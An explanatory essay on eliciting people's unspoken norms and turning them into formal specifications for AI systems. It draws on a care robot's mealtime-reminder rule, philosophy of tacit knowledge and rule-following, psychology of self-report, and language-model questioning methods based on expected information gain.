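# Eliciting unspoken norms from people and turning them into formal specifications

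## What it means to elicit an unspoken norm

Norm elicitation is the practice of drawing out the standards by which people judge behaviour, including standards they have never put into words. AI developers need it because a robot or chatbot has only what its makers wrote down or trained into it, and the people who know what is acceptable on a hospital ward or in a family kitchen have seldom recorded it. The software that does this work is called an eliciting system, and it now usually runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It asks people questions, shows them relevant documents, drafts rules and asks them to correct the drafts.

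In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype care robot, an arm on a wheeled base, for a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. When a mealtime comes, the robot must tell the user within ten minutes. To avoid interrupting at the wrong moment, it postpones the reminder if a yes-or-no reading, "user occupied", is true. The definition of that reading covers "personal activities that should not be interrupted" but doesn't specify which activities those are. The user and a good carer know, more or less, whether a phone call, a nap, a prayer or the last five minutes of a quiz show counts, but nobody has said so explicitly.

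### Norms, stakeholders and preferences

A norm is a shared standard for what behaviour is acceptable in a group or role. It is tacit when people use it to judge cases but have not stated it. They may be unable to state it, often because they learned it by example. Stakeholders are the people who will use, run, regulate or be affected by a system, and whose standards its rules should express. For the robot, they are the user, the relatives, the carers and the regulator of home care. Elicitation means finding out what stakeholders want or consider acceptable by asking them, showing them cases or watching them. The result is a specification, a written statement of what the system must, may and must not do.

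Norms differ from personal preferences. Whether the robot uses a chime or a voice is a matter of preference, so the user can settle it by saying which she likes. Rolling into the bathroom to announce lunch violates a norm, because it would also be wrong if a human carer did it, or if it happened to the resident next door. "Don't disturb me during my programme" could express either a norm or a preference. One way to find out is to ask whether a carer who disturbed her would deserve a complaint or would merely be unwelcome.

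A group's norm can also conflict with what one of its members prefers. *LoSoNA* (2026), a test of how well language models pick up the local customs of group chats, includes an office channel with the unstated norm that colleagues answer how-to questions by pointing to a resource, never by giving the answer. One engineer asks for a command-line option and learns only which section of which file contains it. He would probably have preferred the option itself, but a system that gave it to him would break the channel's norm.

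### From a paragraph to a formula

Specifications vary in how exact they are. The loosest is a paragraph of principles, which might say that the robot respects the user's dignity, offers help without pressing it, and puts safety before convenience. A person can read and agree with that paragraph, but two engineers can build quite different robots from it.

Stating a rule's exceptions makes it more precise. An example is "At mealtime, tell the user within ten minutes, unless the user is occupied; in that case, remind them later." The "unless" clause is a defeater, which suspends or replaces a rule in stated circumstances.

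At the exact end stands the formal specification, in a language with fixed meaning that a program can check. Calinescu and colleagues give the same robot a rule for fires: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes. In ordinary first-order logic, with time in minutes, that becomes

∀t [ SmokeAlarm(t) → ∃s ( t ≤ s ≤ t + 2 ∧ CallSupport(s) ) ]

or, for every time t at which the alarm sounds, there is a time s, no more than two minutes later, at which the robot calls. Given a log of the robot's actions, a program can decide whether the robot obeyed.

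However, making a rule formal does not supply its missing content. The mealtime rule also has a formal version, and a program can confirm that the robot postponed lunch whenever the "occupied" reading was true, but it cannot determine whether a phone call should have made it true. The unspoken norm is now in the definition of "occupied" rather than in the rule itself, and only a stakeholder can supply it.

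### Standards suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a robot that learns only what its user likes, and not the norms, has the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and those preferences change with context, time and the views of others. Preferences are therefore good evidence of a person's standards but should not replace them. A system that does one job for one person should follow the standards for that job. A general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, who admits to being unsure what the person wants, does not pretend that a hard choice is easy, and may refuse to help harm someone else.

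They add that developers already work this way but describe it differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate higher. The raters mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than how much they would personally enjoy it.

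The argument gets harder when a system affects many people. One traditional answer is to add up their preferences. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports it: if each person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, if all of them share the same beliefs, and if the system must prefer whatever everyone prefers, then the system's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of theirs,

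U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the sum needs a complete scale of value for each person and a way of comparing the scales, and that people often have neither. In the care home, nobody can say how much privacy in the bathroom is worth a hot lunch, or how much annoyance to the user is worth sparing her daughter some worry. They also doubt that any developer under commercial pressure would build a system that impartially maximises everyone's welfare. They propose instead that stakeholders negotiate and agree on the norms for each kind of system, and that each norm should have a justification no stakeholder can reasonably reject. People can agree on a few requirements without agreeing on how to rank every outcome, and the system then has far less to learn.

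This proposal is weakest when the parties to a negotiation hold bad values, because the procedure then risks endorsing those values, as Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position*. Where people treat bribes and favouritism as ordinary, an assistant that follows the local norm will help with the bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead set competence as the goal in advance, with factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits that no local agreement can lift. A related worry is who gets to negotiate. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) locates power in control over information, including who collects it and who is left out of it. In elicitation, whoever chooses the respondents and words the questions has that control, and can easily leave out a user with a failing memory.

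Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by counting only the norms that people would accept under fair conditions. A norm of bribery fails because the people who have to pay can reasonably reject it. But this standard gives the eliciting system more to do, because what a carer and a daughter actually agree on is only evidence of what all the parties would agree on under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) accepts that the full ideal, a negotiation with perfect information and unlimited time, is unattainable, and proposes less demanding approximations for particular situations. An interview with the people concerned could be one of them.

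How much the objection matters depends on the norm. Kazeev and Phan themselves leave conventions, and a broad range of legitimate trade-offs, to local variation, and the right moment to announce lunch is well within that range. But agreement among the people who happened to be in the room should not settle whether the robot may tell the family what its camera saw.

### Ask, show, draft, check

Most eliciting systems follow some version of the same four steps.

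Elicitation begins with asking people questions, and questions about specific cases work better than questions about principles. "Should the robot respect your privacy?" will get a yes and little else. "You are on the phone to your daughter and lunch is ready. Should the robot speak?" invites an answer with a reason. Much then depends on the follow-up questions. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists common interviewer mistakes, including accepting unclear or contradictory words without asking for clarification and leaving the stakeholder's tacit assumptions unexamined. Suppose the user answers that the robot should not bother her when she is busy. If the interviewer writes down "busy" without asking what she means by it, the rule still won't specify when the robot should leave her alone.

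Documents bring in concerns the person would not think to mention. Calinescu and colleagues start from UNESCO and OECD principles, the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and guidance from bodies such as Britain's Care Quality Commission. A camera that can spot a fall also films visitors, and anyone who consults data protection law will have to consider this even if the user doesn't mention it. A care plan might show that the user takes tablets with food, and she may then want to limit how long lunch can be delayed.

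Drafting turns this material into rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' process, stakeholders first choose an observable proxy for each principle. For autonomy, for example, they can use assent, which the robot can detect through speech recognition. Then they write a base rule and attach its defeaters. Sometimes the draft requires an ability the robot lacks. The "occupied" reading, for example, was added to the robot's design after research into the robot's normative requirements showed the need for it.

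The last step is to check the draft for faults in the rules and to try it on cases. A program can look for faults, such as two rules that the robot cannot both obey. Its output is hard for an ethicist or a nurse to read, so Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use a language model to explain each clash in plain words. *Reading the Room* (2026) gives a short set of instructions for the second check, written for a language model that has guessed a community's hidden norm from transcripts. The model must compare its guess with every transcript, look for counterexamples, decide whether the guess was too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and then revise or confirm it. When the norm comes from a live stakeholder, her verdicts on cases replace the transcripts.

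If a check fails, everyone goes back a step, and the process may end without a rule. Calinescu and colleagues consider it a good outcome if stakeholders cannot agree and the project stops, because then no one deploys a robot that violates their norms.

### Where the method comes from

Builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, faced this difficulty long before language models, because they had to get their rules from specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, used several hundred if-then rules drawn from physicians' knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called acquiring such knowledge its bottleneck, because specialists who judged cases well were often poor at explaining how they did it.

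Software engineers met the same problem with clients in requirements engineering, the early stage of a project when a team works out what a system should do. In *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, Goguen and Linde (1993) surveyed methods ranging from questionnaires and interviews to close study of recorded conversation. They warned of what social scientists call the say-do problem, the gap between how people describe an activity and how they carry it out. They also showed that a fixed question may not allow for the respondent's answer. In one survey transcript, an interviewer asks a respondent to choose between Republican, Democrat and Independent, and he answers that he thinks of himself as a Christian, which is not an option on the form. For tacit knowledge, they favoured watching people at work, though they conceded that requirements engineers had hardly tried such techniques.

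They argued that the client has no ready-made picture of the future system for an interviewer to extract, which complicates the idea of "elicitation". The client knows the organisation, the engineers know what is technically possible, and they work out the requirements together in conversation. Similarly, the user of a care robot has views about people who interrupt her, but may never have considered being interrupted by a machine.

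Interviews nevertheless remained the standard tool. In the abstract of *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Interview Techniques*, Reichental calls them the technique of choice among business software practitioners, but notes wide agreement that experts struggle to articulate tacit knowledge in them.

### Two questions for the evidence

An elicited norm should predict the person's judgement on new cases, and their approval of a draft is weak evidence that it does. Goguen and Linde report on workers who wanted a space for working together and agreed to a plan to extend a long table. Once the extension was built, its angle made it harder to look at documents together than before. A better test uses held-out cases, which played no part in the questioning. The stakeholder judges each case, someone else applies the rule to it, and the two sets of verdicts are compared. A fair test also needs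 a baseline, because a language model can guess without asking anything that people dislike interruptions in the bathroom, and the questions should be credited only with the improvement over such guesses.

Translating an elicited norm into exact language can change its meaning. In the English version of the mealtime rule, "remind them later" plainly means later the same lunchtime. The formal version sets no time limit on the postponement, so a robot could put off lunch until evening without breaking the rule. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) studies this stage with programming tasks instead of social norms. A language model asks clarifying questions, with a limit of either three or ten, and writes a fuller description in plain language. A formaliser, the model or person that does the translating, then produces a version in Lean, a language whose statements and proofs a computer can check.

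A rule can pass either test and fail the other. A translator may perfectly translate a rule that the user would reject the first time she got a phone call. A rule that always matches her judgement may also depend on a condition, such as being "busy", that no sensor can detect.

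## Why people cannot simply write their norms down

If the makers of the mealtime robot asked its user to write down everything that counts as being occupied, her list would probably fall short, though it would take far less effort than an interview. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and economists have given reasons for this, and the reasons call for different remedies. Another question may help if she merely forgot something, but more questions of the same sort will not help if she cannot put her standard into words.

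### Knowing more than one can tell

Cyclists keep their balance by coordinating many small muscular movements. In some sense they must know how to make these movements, but they cannot list them and may have quite mistaken ideas about them. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on while attending. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on the movements, which she knows only through their effect on the ride. If she turns her full attention to the movements, she can no longer ride.

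Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that judgement works the same way. People recognise a familiar face, or its mood, without being able to say which features they rely on, and medical students have to learn at the bedside what a disease looks like. A carer does something similar when she glances into a room and sees that this is a bad moment. She takes in the resident's posture, the open letter on the table and the silent television, but attends only to what they mean together, so if someone asks how she knew, she may say that it was obvious.

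Polanyi's examples also suggest that people can judge cases even when they cannot describe the features they rely on. The British police of his day kept a slide file of 550 facial features, and a witness built a composite picture by picking the closest eyes, lips and chin. The composite was only one clue among others, and richer material sometimes worked better. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking about. A two-line description of a case may, like those pictures, leave out the features people rely on.

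He conceded that some of this knowledge can become explicit. Psychologists had shown people nonsense syllables and given them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned. In a related experiment, some subjects did work out the pattern and avoided the shocks on purpose.

How much an interviewer can recover depends on why the knowledge went unsaid. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins uses this basis to distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational knowledge, which people could describe if someone took the trouble; somatic knowledge, which is in the body, like balance on a bicycle; and collective knowledge, which belongs to a society, like the rules of a language.

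Relational knowledge could be stated, but people leave it unsaid because they are keeping a secret or do not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls the second case "mismatched saliences". For example, because everyone around the user knows that she prays at noon, she never mentions it. An interviewer who thinks to ask about a norm like that can usually recover it with a direct question.

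Somatic knowledge can also be made explicit, though seldom by asking the person who has it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle. To correct an angle of imbalance α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius r satisfies r ∝ v²/α. Cyclists don't ride by this formula, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. A carer's knowledge of how firmly they may hold a resident's arm on the stairs is also partly somatic, and sensors on the hands of good carers could measure the force even though the carers can't state it.

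Most norms depend on collective knowledge, which Collins holds nobody can make explicit, as far as anyone can now foresee. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Interviewers who ask about norms are trying to elicit the same kind of judgement about what a group finds acceptable.

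Questioning people may still reveal some of their norms. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, recount how Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional and its author was a physics professor, but the physicists chose to ignore it, and Collins asked why. They gave seven reasons, including that they had never heard of the journal, that its authors mostly cited one another, and that this was a "typical cranky anti-relativity paper". Collins added an eighth from his own understanding of science: their training had directed their attention elsewhere long before the paper arrived.

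Experts could thus give most of their reasons once they had an actual paper in front of them. But Collins drew up the list himself, and he does not report testing whether an outsider using it would reject the same papers. There is reason to doubt that they would. The physicists named mutual citation as a feature but did not say how much was too much. Collins and Thorne point out that this habit could conceivably be turned into an index, but it would be hard to know where to set the limit.

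Some practices have no knowledge behind them for an interview to find. Early builders of the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser, could succeed without knowing that the length of the lead to the top electrode mattered, if they copied a working model with a short lead. Collins has used this as an example of tacit knowledge, but Thornton objects that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead, so there was no knowledge to be tacit. Care homes have habits like this too. If the night staff always leave one door ajar because their predecessors did, an observer will record the habit, but only the staff and residents can say whether closing the door would be wrong.

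A system that uses a language model to elicit norms starts at a disadvantage. Collins and Thorne argue that such models learn from written text, whereas experts pass on their standards mostly in speech, within closed groups. They allow that a model might arrive at similar criteria from writing alone. Still, the guesses a model makes without elicitation, which are the baseline elicitation has to beat, should be worst for groups that talk a lot and write little, such as care home staff.

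### No text settles all its own applications

Even if the user writes down a rule, something still has to determine how it applies to the next case, and Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) shows how hard it is to say what. A pupil who has learned to add two writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both his rule and hers. She could explain how to read "add two", but he could misread that explanation too, and every further one she gave.

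Asking people to judge cases runs into the same difficulty. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2n, but it also fits 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), whose fifth term is 34. Suppose that whether the robot may speak depends on five yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is on the phone and whether she has a visitor. There are then 2⁵ = 32 possible situations, and since speaking may be acceptable or unacceptable in each, there are 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion. After the user has judged ten situations, 2²² rules, about 4.2 million, still fit all her answers. Only an assumption about which rules are likely can narrow them down, and people who share a way of life make such assumptions without noticing.

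The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) starts from Saul Kripke's reading, in which the puzzle casts doubt on whether there are any facts about what words mean. *The Paradox in PU § 201* explains that Wittgenstein himself rejected the premise behind the regress, that understanding an expression always requires interpreting it. He saw following a rule as a practice, and thought people show their grasp of a rule in what they do from case to case. Thornton uses the same passages to argue, against Collins, that a teacher who explains by examples has no fuller explanation of her own for the pupil to guess.

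A short written rule can therefore be adequate between people who share the practice. A new carer who reads "not when she's occupied" will apply it much as the old one did, whereas a conventional program will apply whatever test its engineers wrote for "occupied". A language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing, but experiments are needed to show how closely its use of such rules matches people's.

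Lawyers know a milder form of the problem. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its wording does not settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy automobile. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this the open texture of rules. He thought that people's aims, as well as their words, leave some cases undecided. Those who ban vehicles want a peaceful park, but they have not yet considered how much peace to give up for a child's electric car. When such a case arises they have to choose, and the choice makes their aim more definite.

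Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, doubted that words alone fix even the core of a rule's meaning. He asked whether a rule against vehicles in the park would exclude a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He then imagined a fine for sleeping in a railway station, and two men before the judge. One is a passenger who dozed off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller thought a judge could fine only the second man and still be faithful to the law, because applying a rule requires some idea of its purpose.

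Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, finds Fuller's sleeping passenger a better example than his truck. A truck fixed to a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, but the passenger was undeniably asleep, so the rule's wording conflicts with the sensible outcome. Schauer then uses Fuller's examples against him, arguing that they trouble readers only because the words have a meaning apart from the particular occasion. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead of mounting a truck, nobody would have thought the vehicle ban applied.

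In the mealtime rule, dozing in front of the television is a penumbral case of being occupied, and the interviewer can only ask the user whether it should count. A phone call is a core case, but if the caller is her daughter asking whether she has had lunch yet, a reminder would be welcome and the rule gives the wrong result. To find such cases, an interviewer has to ask what the rule is for and then invent situations in which its wording conflicts with its purpose.

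### Exceptions without end

John McDowell applied Wittgenstein's point to ethics in his 1979 article *Virtue and Reason*. He imagined a person of sound moral judgement who writes down what it requires, as subtly as she can. He argued that she will still meet cases where applying her code mechanically strikes her as wrong. This need not mean she has changed her mind, since no universal formula could have captured her outlook. McDowell thought it a prejudice to believe that consistent judgement must have a formula behind it, since even continuing a series of numbers depends on a shared sense of how to go on.

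Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy add that the same fact can count in favour of an act in one case and not in another. In Dancy's example, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Similarly, the fact that the user is alone is often a reason for a care robot to speak, since no visitor will mind, but on the anniversary of her husband's death it may be a reason to keep quiet.

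Reasons that vary in this way do not rule out rules, however. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in *Principled Ethics*, their book of 2006, that a principle can include the conditions under which a reason fails. John Horty, in *Reasons as Defaults*, used default logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, to model reasons that behave as Dancy describes. A simplified mealtime rule of this type is

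Mealtime(t) ∧ ¬D₁(t) ∧ … ∧ ¬Dₖ(t) → Remind(t)

where each D is a defeater, and stakeholders can add another whenever a case shows the need for it.

The dispute is then about whether the list of defeaters ever ends. McDowell is probably right that it does not for the whole of a good person's life. A robot that announces lunch needs a much shorter list, because it has few possible actions and most moral complications never come up in its job. Its makers can also estimate how often an exception they haven't listed will occur. If n randomly chosen meals pass without a new exception, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of unlisted exceptions is below roughly 3/n, which is one in a hundred for 300 meals.

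That estimate assumes that future meals will resemble past ones and that somebody would have noticed an exception. It also ignores how much harm each exception does, and a cheerful lunch announcement on the day of a bereavement could do more harm than fifty badly timed ones. A rule with revisable exceptions is probably good enough for a limited role where mistakes are mild or a person can step in. This reply becomes weaker as the role widens, and it gives little support for relying on such a rule in a general-purpose assistant.

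### Misreported reasons and constructed preferences

The arguments so far assume that stakeholders describe their own standards honestly but incompletely. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged that assumption in their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their judgements and give whatever explanation seems plausible. They noted that outsiders who knew only the basic situation tended to offer the same explanations as the participants.

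People's explanations of their behaviour may not give the real reasons for it. For example, a carer may say she left a resident alone because he looked tired, when she was actually late for her break. If an interviewer records her explanation as a defeater (an exception to a norm), the robot will follow a rule that didn't guide her behaviour. Participants in elicitation experiments sometimes contradict a rule they have just stated.

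Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in a 1980 article, *Verbal Reports as Data*, that the quality of a report depends on what people are asked to report. People are poor at reconstructing why they did something and much better at saying what they are thinking while they do it. An interviewer can therefore ask for a verdict on a case, change one feature at a time, and see which changes alter it.

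Interviews are also better suited to finding people's norms than to finding out why shoppers chose a pair of stockings. A norm is a standard people are prepared to stand by, whereas the shoppers would have rejected position as a reason for their choice. The carer's stated reason may therefore be good evidence of what she thinks acceptable, even if she actually acted out of haste.

Other psychologists doubted that people always have a settled view to report. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered participants pairs of bets. One bet in a typical pair gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost equal:

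0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95

0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94

Many people chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the risky bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. People seem to focus on the odds when choosing and on the dollar amounts when pricing. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out a preference only when asked, and that the way they are asked shapes the result. Asking a user "When may the robot interrupt you?" could therefore produce different boundaries than asking "When must it leave you alone?"

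Elicitation probably uncovers some norms and creates others. The user has firm views about intrusions into the bathroom, and any competent interviewer will find them. If she has never thought about a machine interrupting her, her answer settles the matter, much as the park's rule-makers settle the case of the toy car. Making a norm this way is fine if she understands that she is deciding something and endorses the result. The danger is that the questioner decides for her without her noticing.

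Her endorsement offers only limited protection. In a 2012 study, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the moral statements participants had just rated. Sixty-nine per cent of the participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked. Endorsement is more reliable if the user has seen a rival draft and gives the same answer to a differently worded question on another day. Norms are also shared, so she cannot create one unless the carers accept it too.

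### Contracts and the norms around them

Economists approach unwritten norms by asking how hard it would be to write everything down. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody writes one, because the parties cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that the reward engineers set for a robot is incomplete for similar reasons. In their example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot takes the shortest route and knocks the vase over, because the reward does not depend on the vase.

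A human worker paid by the piece would walk round the vase, although her contract does not mention vases either. She knows that her employer would object, that a court could read a duty of care into the contract, and that her colleagues would think badly of her. Contracts can be short because a community's norms and sanctions fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that a robot also needs some way to predict how the community would judge an act that the contract leaves open.

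If the obstacle is the effort of writing norms down, though, a language model that questions stakeholders should reduce that effort and let them write longer specifications than before. Parties to a contract can also renegotiate when they reach a gap, and a robot could likewise stop and ask, which would save the vase. Asking works badly at mealtimes, because a robot that asks the user whether she is occupied has already interrupted her. The robot must also recognise that it has reached a gap, and nothing in the box-carrier's reward would indicate one.

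Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument also implies that people are least likely to mention the norms they take most for granted. For example, a family is unlikely to tell a new carer not to read the resident's letters.

### What each argument predicts

For an interviewer, the arguments amount to different predictions about which method will recover which norms.

| Argument | Direct questions recover | Concrete cases bring out | Observation has to supply |
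|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (Polanyi, Collins) | Norms that went unsaid because nobody asked | Many of a group's reasons, though not their thresholds | Bodily standards, such as how firmly to hold an arm |
| Rule-following and open texture (Wittgenstein, Hart, Fuller) | The rule's wording, clear applications and purpose | Borderline cases, and clear ones where the rule gives a bad result | How people who share the practice go on |
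| Uncodifiability (McDowell, Dancy) | The general rule and its familiar exceptions | Further exceptions, one at a time | Exceptions that nobody thought to invent |
| Misreported reasons (Nisbett and Wilson) | Standards people will stand by | Features that change their verdicts | What moves people when they act |
| Constructed preferences (Lichtenstein and Slovic) | Views that were firm beforehand | Views that change with the wording | Whether people live by the answers they gave |
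| Incomplete contracts (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield) | Terms that seem worth stating | Terms people take for granted until a case breaks them | What the community punishes or lets pass |

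## How a system gets from questions and documents to a draft rule

An interviewer who wants to know when the mealtime robot may speak could ask its user hundreds of questions. She will answer perhaps twenty before she tires of them, and some of those will make no difference to what the robot does. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, expressed this trade-off as a formula. In their approach, generative active task elicitation, a language model writes the questions, reads the answers and then predicts what the person would decide in new cases. Let f stand for the person's own verdicts, s for the transcript of the interview, and f̂(s) for the verdicts the model gives after reading the transcript. The best way of asking makes

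α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

as small as possible, on average over the people it will question.

C is the effort required of the person, for instance the number of words she types. A is the average disagreement between her verdicts and the model's over a population of cases. Li and colleagues call A "alignment", which is confusing because it is zero when the model agrees with her about everything. The weights α and β determine how much effort she should put in to avoid a mistake.

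Suppose a five-minute interview produces a rule that disagrees with the user on 4 of 20 cases (A = 0.20), and a fifteen-minute interview produces one that disagrees on 1 of 20 (A = 0.05). With α = 1 per minute and β = 100, the short interview scores 5 + 20 = 25 and the long one scores 15 + 5 = 20, so the extra ten minutes are worth it. With β = 50, the scores are 15 and 17.5, so the short interview is better. In their experiments, Li and colleagues avoided choosing the weights by giving everyone five minutes and comparing the remaining disagreement.

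The formula suits personal tastes better than norms. It treats f as something the person already has when the interview starts, though she may be making up her mind about talking machines as she answers. It also covers only one person. A norm for a care home needs verdicts from carers and relatives too, and somebody has to decide what to do about cases where they disagree. Finally, a simple average counts every mistake equally, so designers have to build any difference in harm into A.

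### Three kinds of question

Older methods leave much of the work to the person. Someone who labels a set of examples, or writes an instruction in one go, has to make sure it covers the awkward cases. Active learning, a standard machine learning technique, picks the most useful example to show her next, but only from a set that somebody has already assembled. A language model can instead write a new question based on her last answer. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, and tried three versions of the instruction.

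In one version, the model invents cases for the user to judge. For the robot, it might write, "Your sister has dropped in and you are looking at old photographs. Lunch is ready. Should the robot speak?" The user can judge such a case even if she has never considered it before and cannot describe her standard. But her verdict does not show which feature of the case decided it. If she answers no, she may object to interruptions during any visit, or only during her sister's.

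A yes-or-no question can be more general, such as "Does having a visitor always count as being occupied?" One quick answer covers many cases. But the person answering has to generalise on the spot, and can only confirm or reject an idea the model has already generated. The wording may also suggest the answer.

An open-ended question, such as "When would you rather nobody spoke to you, and why?", gives her the best chance to raise something the model would not have asked about. But it may be too broad to answer well, and it helps only if the model follows up on what she says. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tried open-ended questions about people's taste in news in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. One participant complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Another said it kept repeating the same question.

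Li and colleagues let people answer in their own words in every format, so someone could answer a yes-or-no question with "yes, unless it's my sister", which is a rule with a defeater. An interviewer can also combine the formats. It makes sense to begin with an open question, before more specific ones suggest answers to the user, then ask yes-or-no questions about the activities she names, and use invented cases to find where each exception stops. Li and colleagues did not test this order, but they found that the model often learned more from answers to the questions than from a description the participants wrote themselves.

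### Choosing by expected information gain

Telling a language model to ask informative questions does not ensure that it will. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites studies in which models chose poor questions in the game of twenty questions. Handa and colleagues instead calculated which question to ask. They began with a set of hypotheses about what the person wants and a probability for each. The uncertainty in such a set is its entropy, which for probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

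H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and has the bit as its unit. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy after the answer.

The mealtime robot might have four possible definitions of "occupied", each with a probability of one in four. Under rule A, only a phone call counts. Rule B adds visitors, rule C adds naps as well, and rule D adds television. The entropy is 2 bits, so two well-chosen questions with reliable answers would identify the right rule. The table shows what the robot would do under each rule in five situations, and how many bits of information the system can expect to gain by asking about each situation.

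| | On the phone | With a visitor | Napping | Watching television | Praying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Wait | Speak | Speak | Speak | Speak |
| Rule B | Wait | Wait | Speak | Speak | Speak |
| Rule C | Wait | Wait | Wait | Speak | Speak |
| Rule D | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait | Speak |
| Expected gain if answers are always right | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Expected gain if one answer in ten is wrong | 0 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0 |

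The question about naps splits the rules 2–2. Either answer leaves two equally likely rules, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The question about visitors splits them 1–3. One time in four the answer leaves a single rule, and three times in four it leaves three rules, with an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

People also mishear, hurry or press the wrong button. If one answer in ten is wrong, 0.47 bits of the uncertainty about any answer come from error and give no information about the rule. For naps, both answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit and the gain falls to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. For visitors, the system expects the answer "speak" with probability ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.30, so the uncertainty is 0.88 bits and the gain is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41. The question about naps is still the best one, but two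 questions are no longer enough to identify the rule.

OPEN, a system built by Handa and colleagues, first has a language model list ten features that might matter in a news article, such as whether it discusses science, and rank them by importance. A separate statistical program then generates many imaginary users, or "personas", each weighting those features differently. Each question offers a choice between two options with two features apiece, which gives 990 possible pairs of options. The program picks the pair expected to reveal the most about the user's preferences, and the language model turns it into a readable question with sample articles. After each answer, the program treats the personas that predicted it as more likely to match the user and generates new ones resembling them.

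OPEN does not assume a fixed rate of error. A persona with weights θ chooses option a over option b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·a − θ·b))

so a near tie is close to a coin toss, while a difference of 2 in total weight makes the expected choice 88 per cent likely. Handa and colleagues infer the weights from choices because people find weights hard to state.

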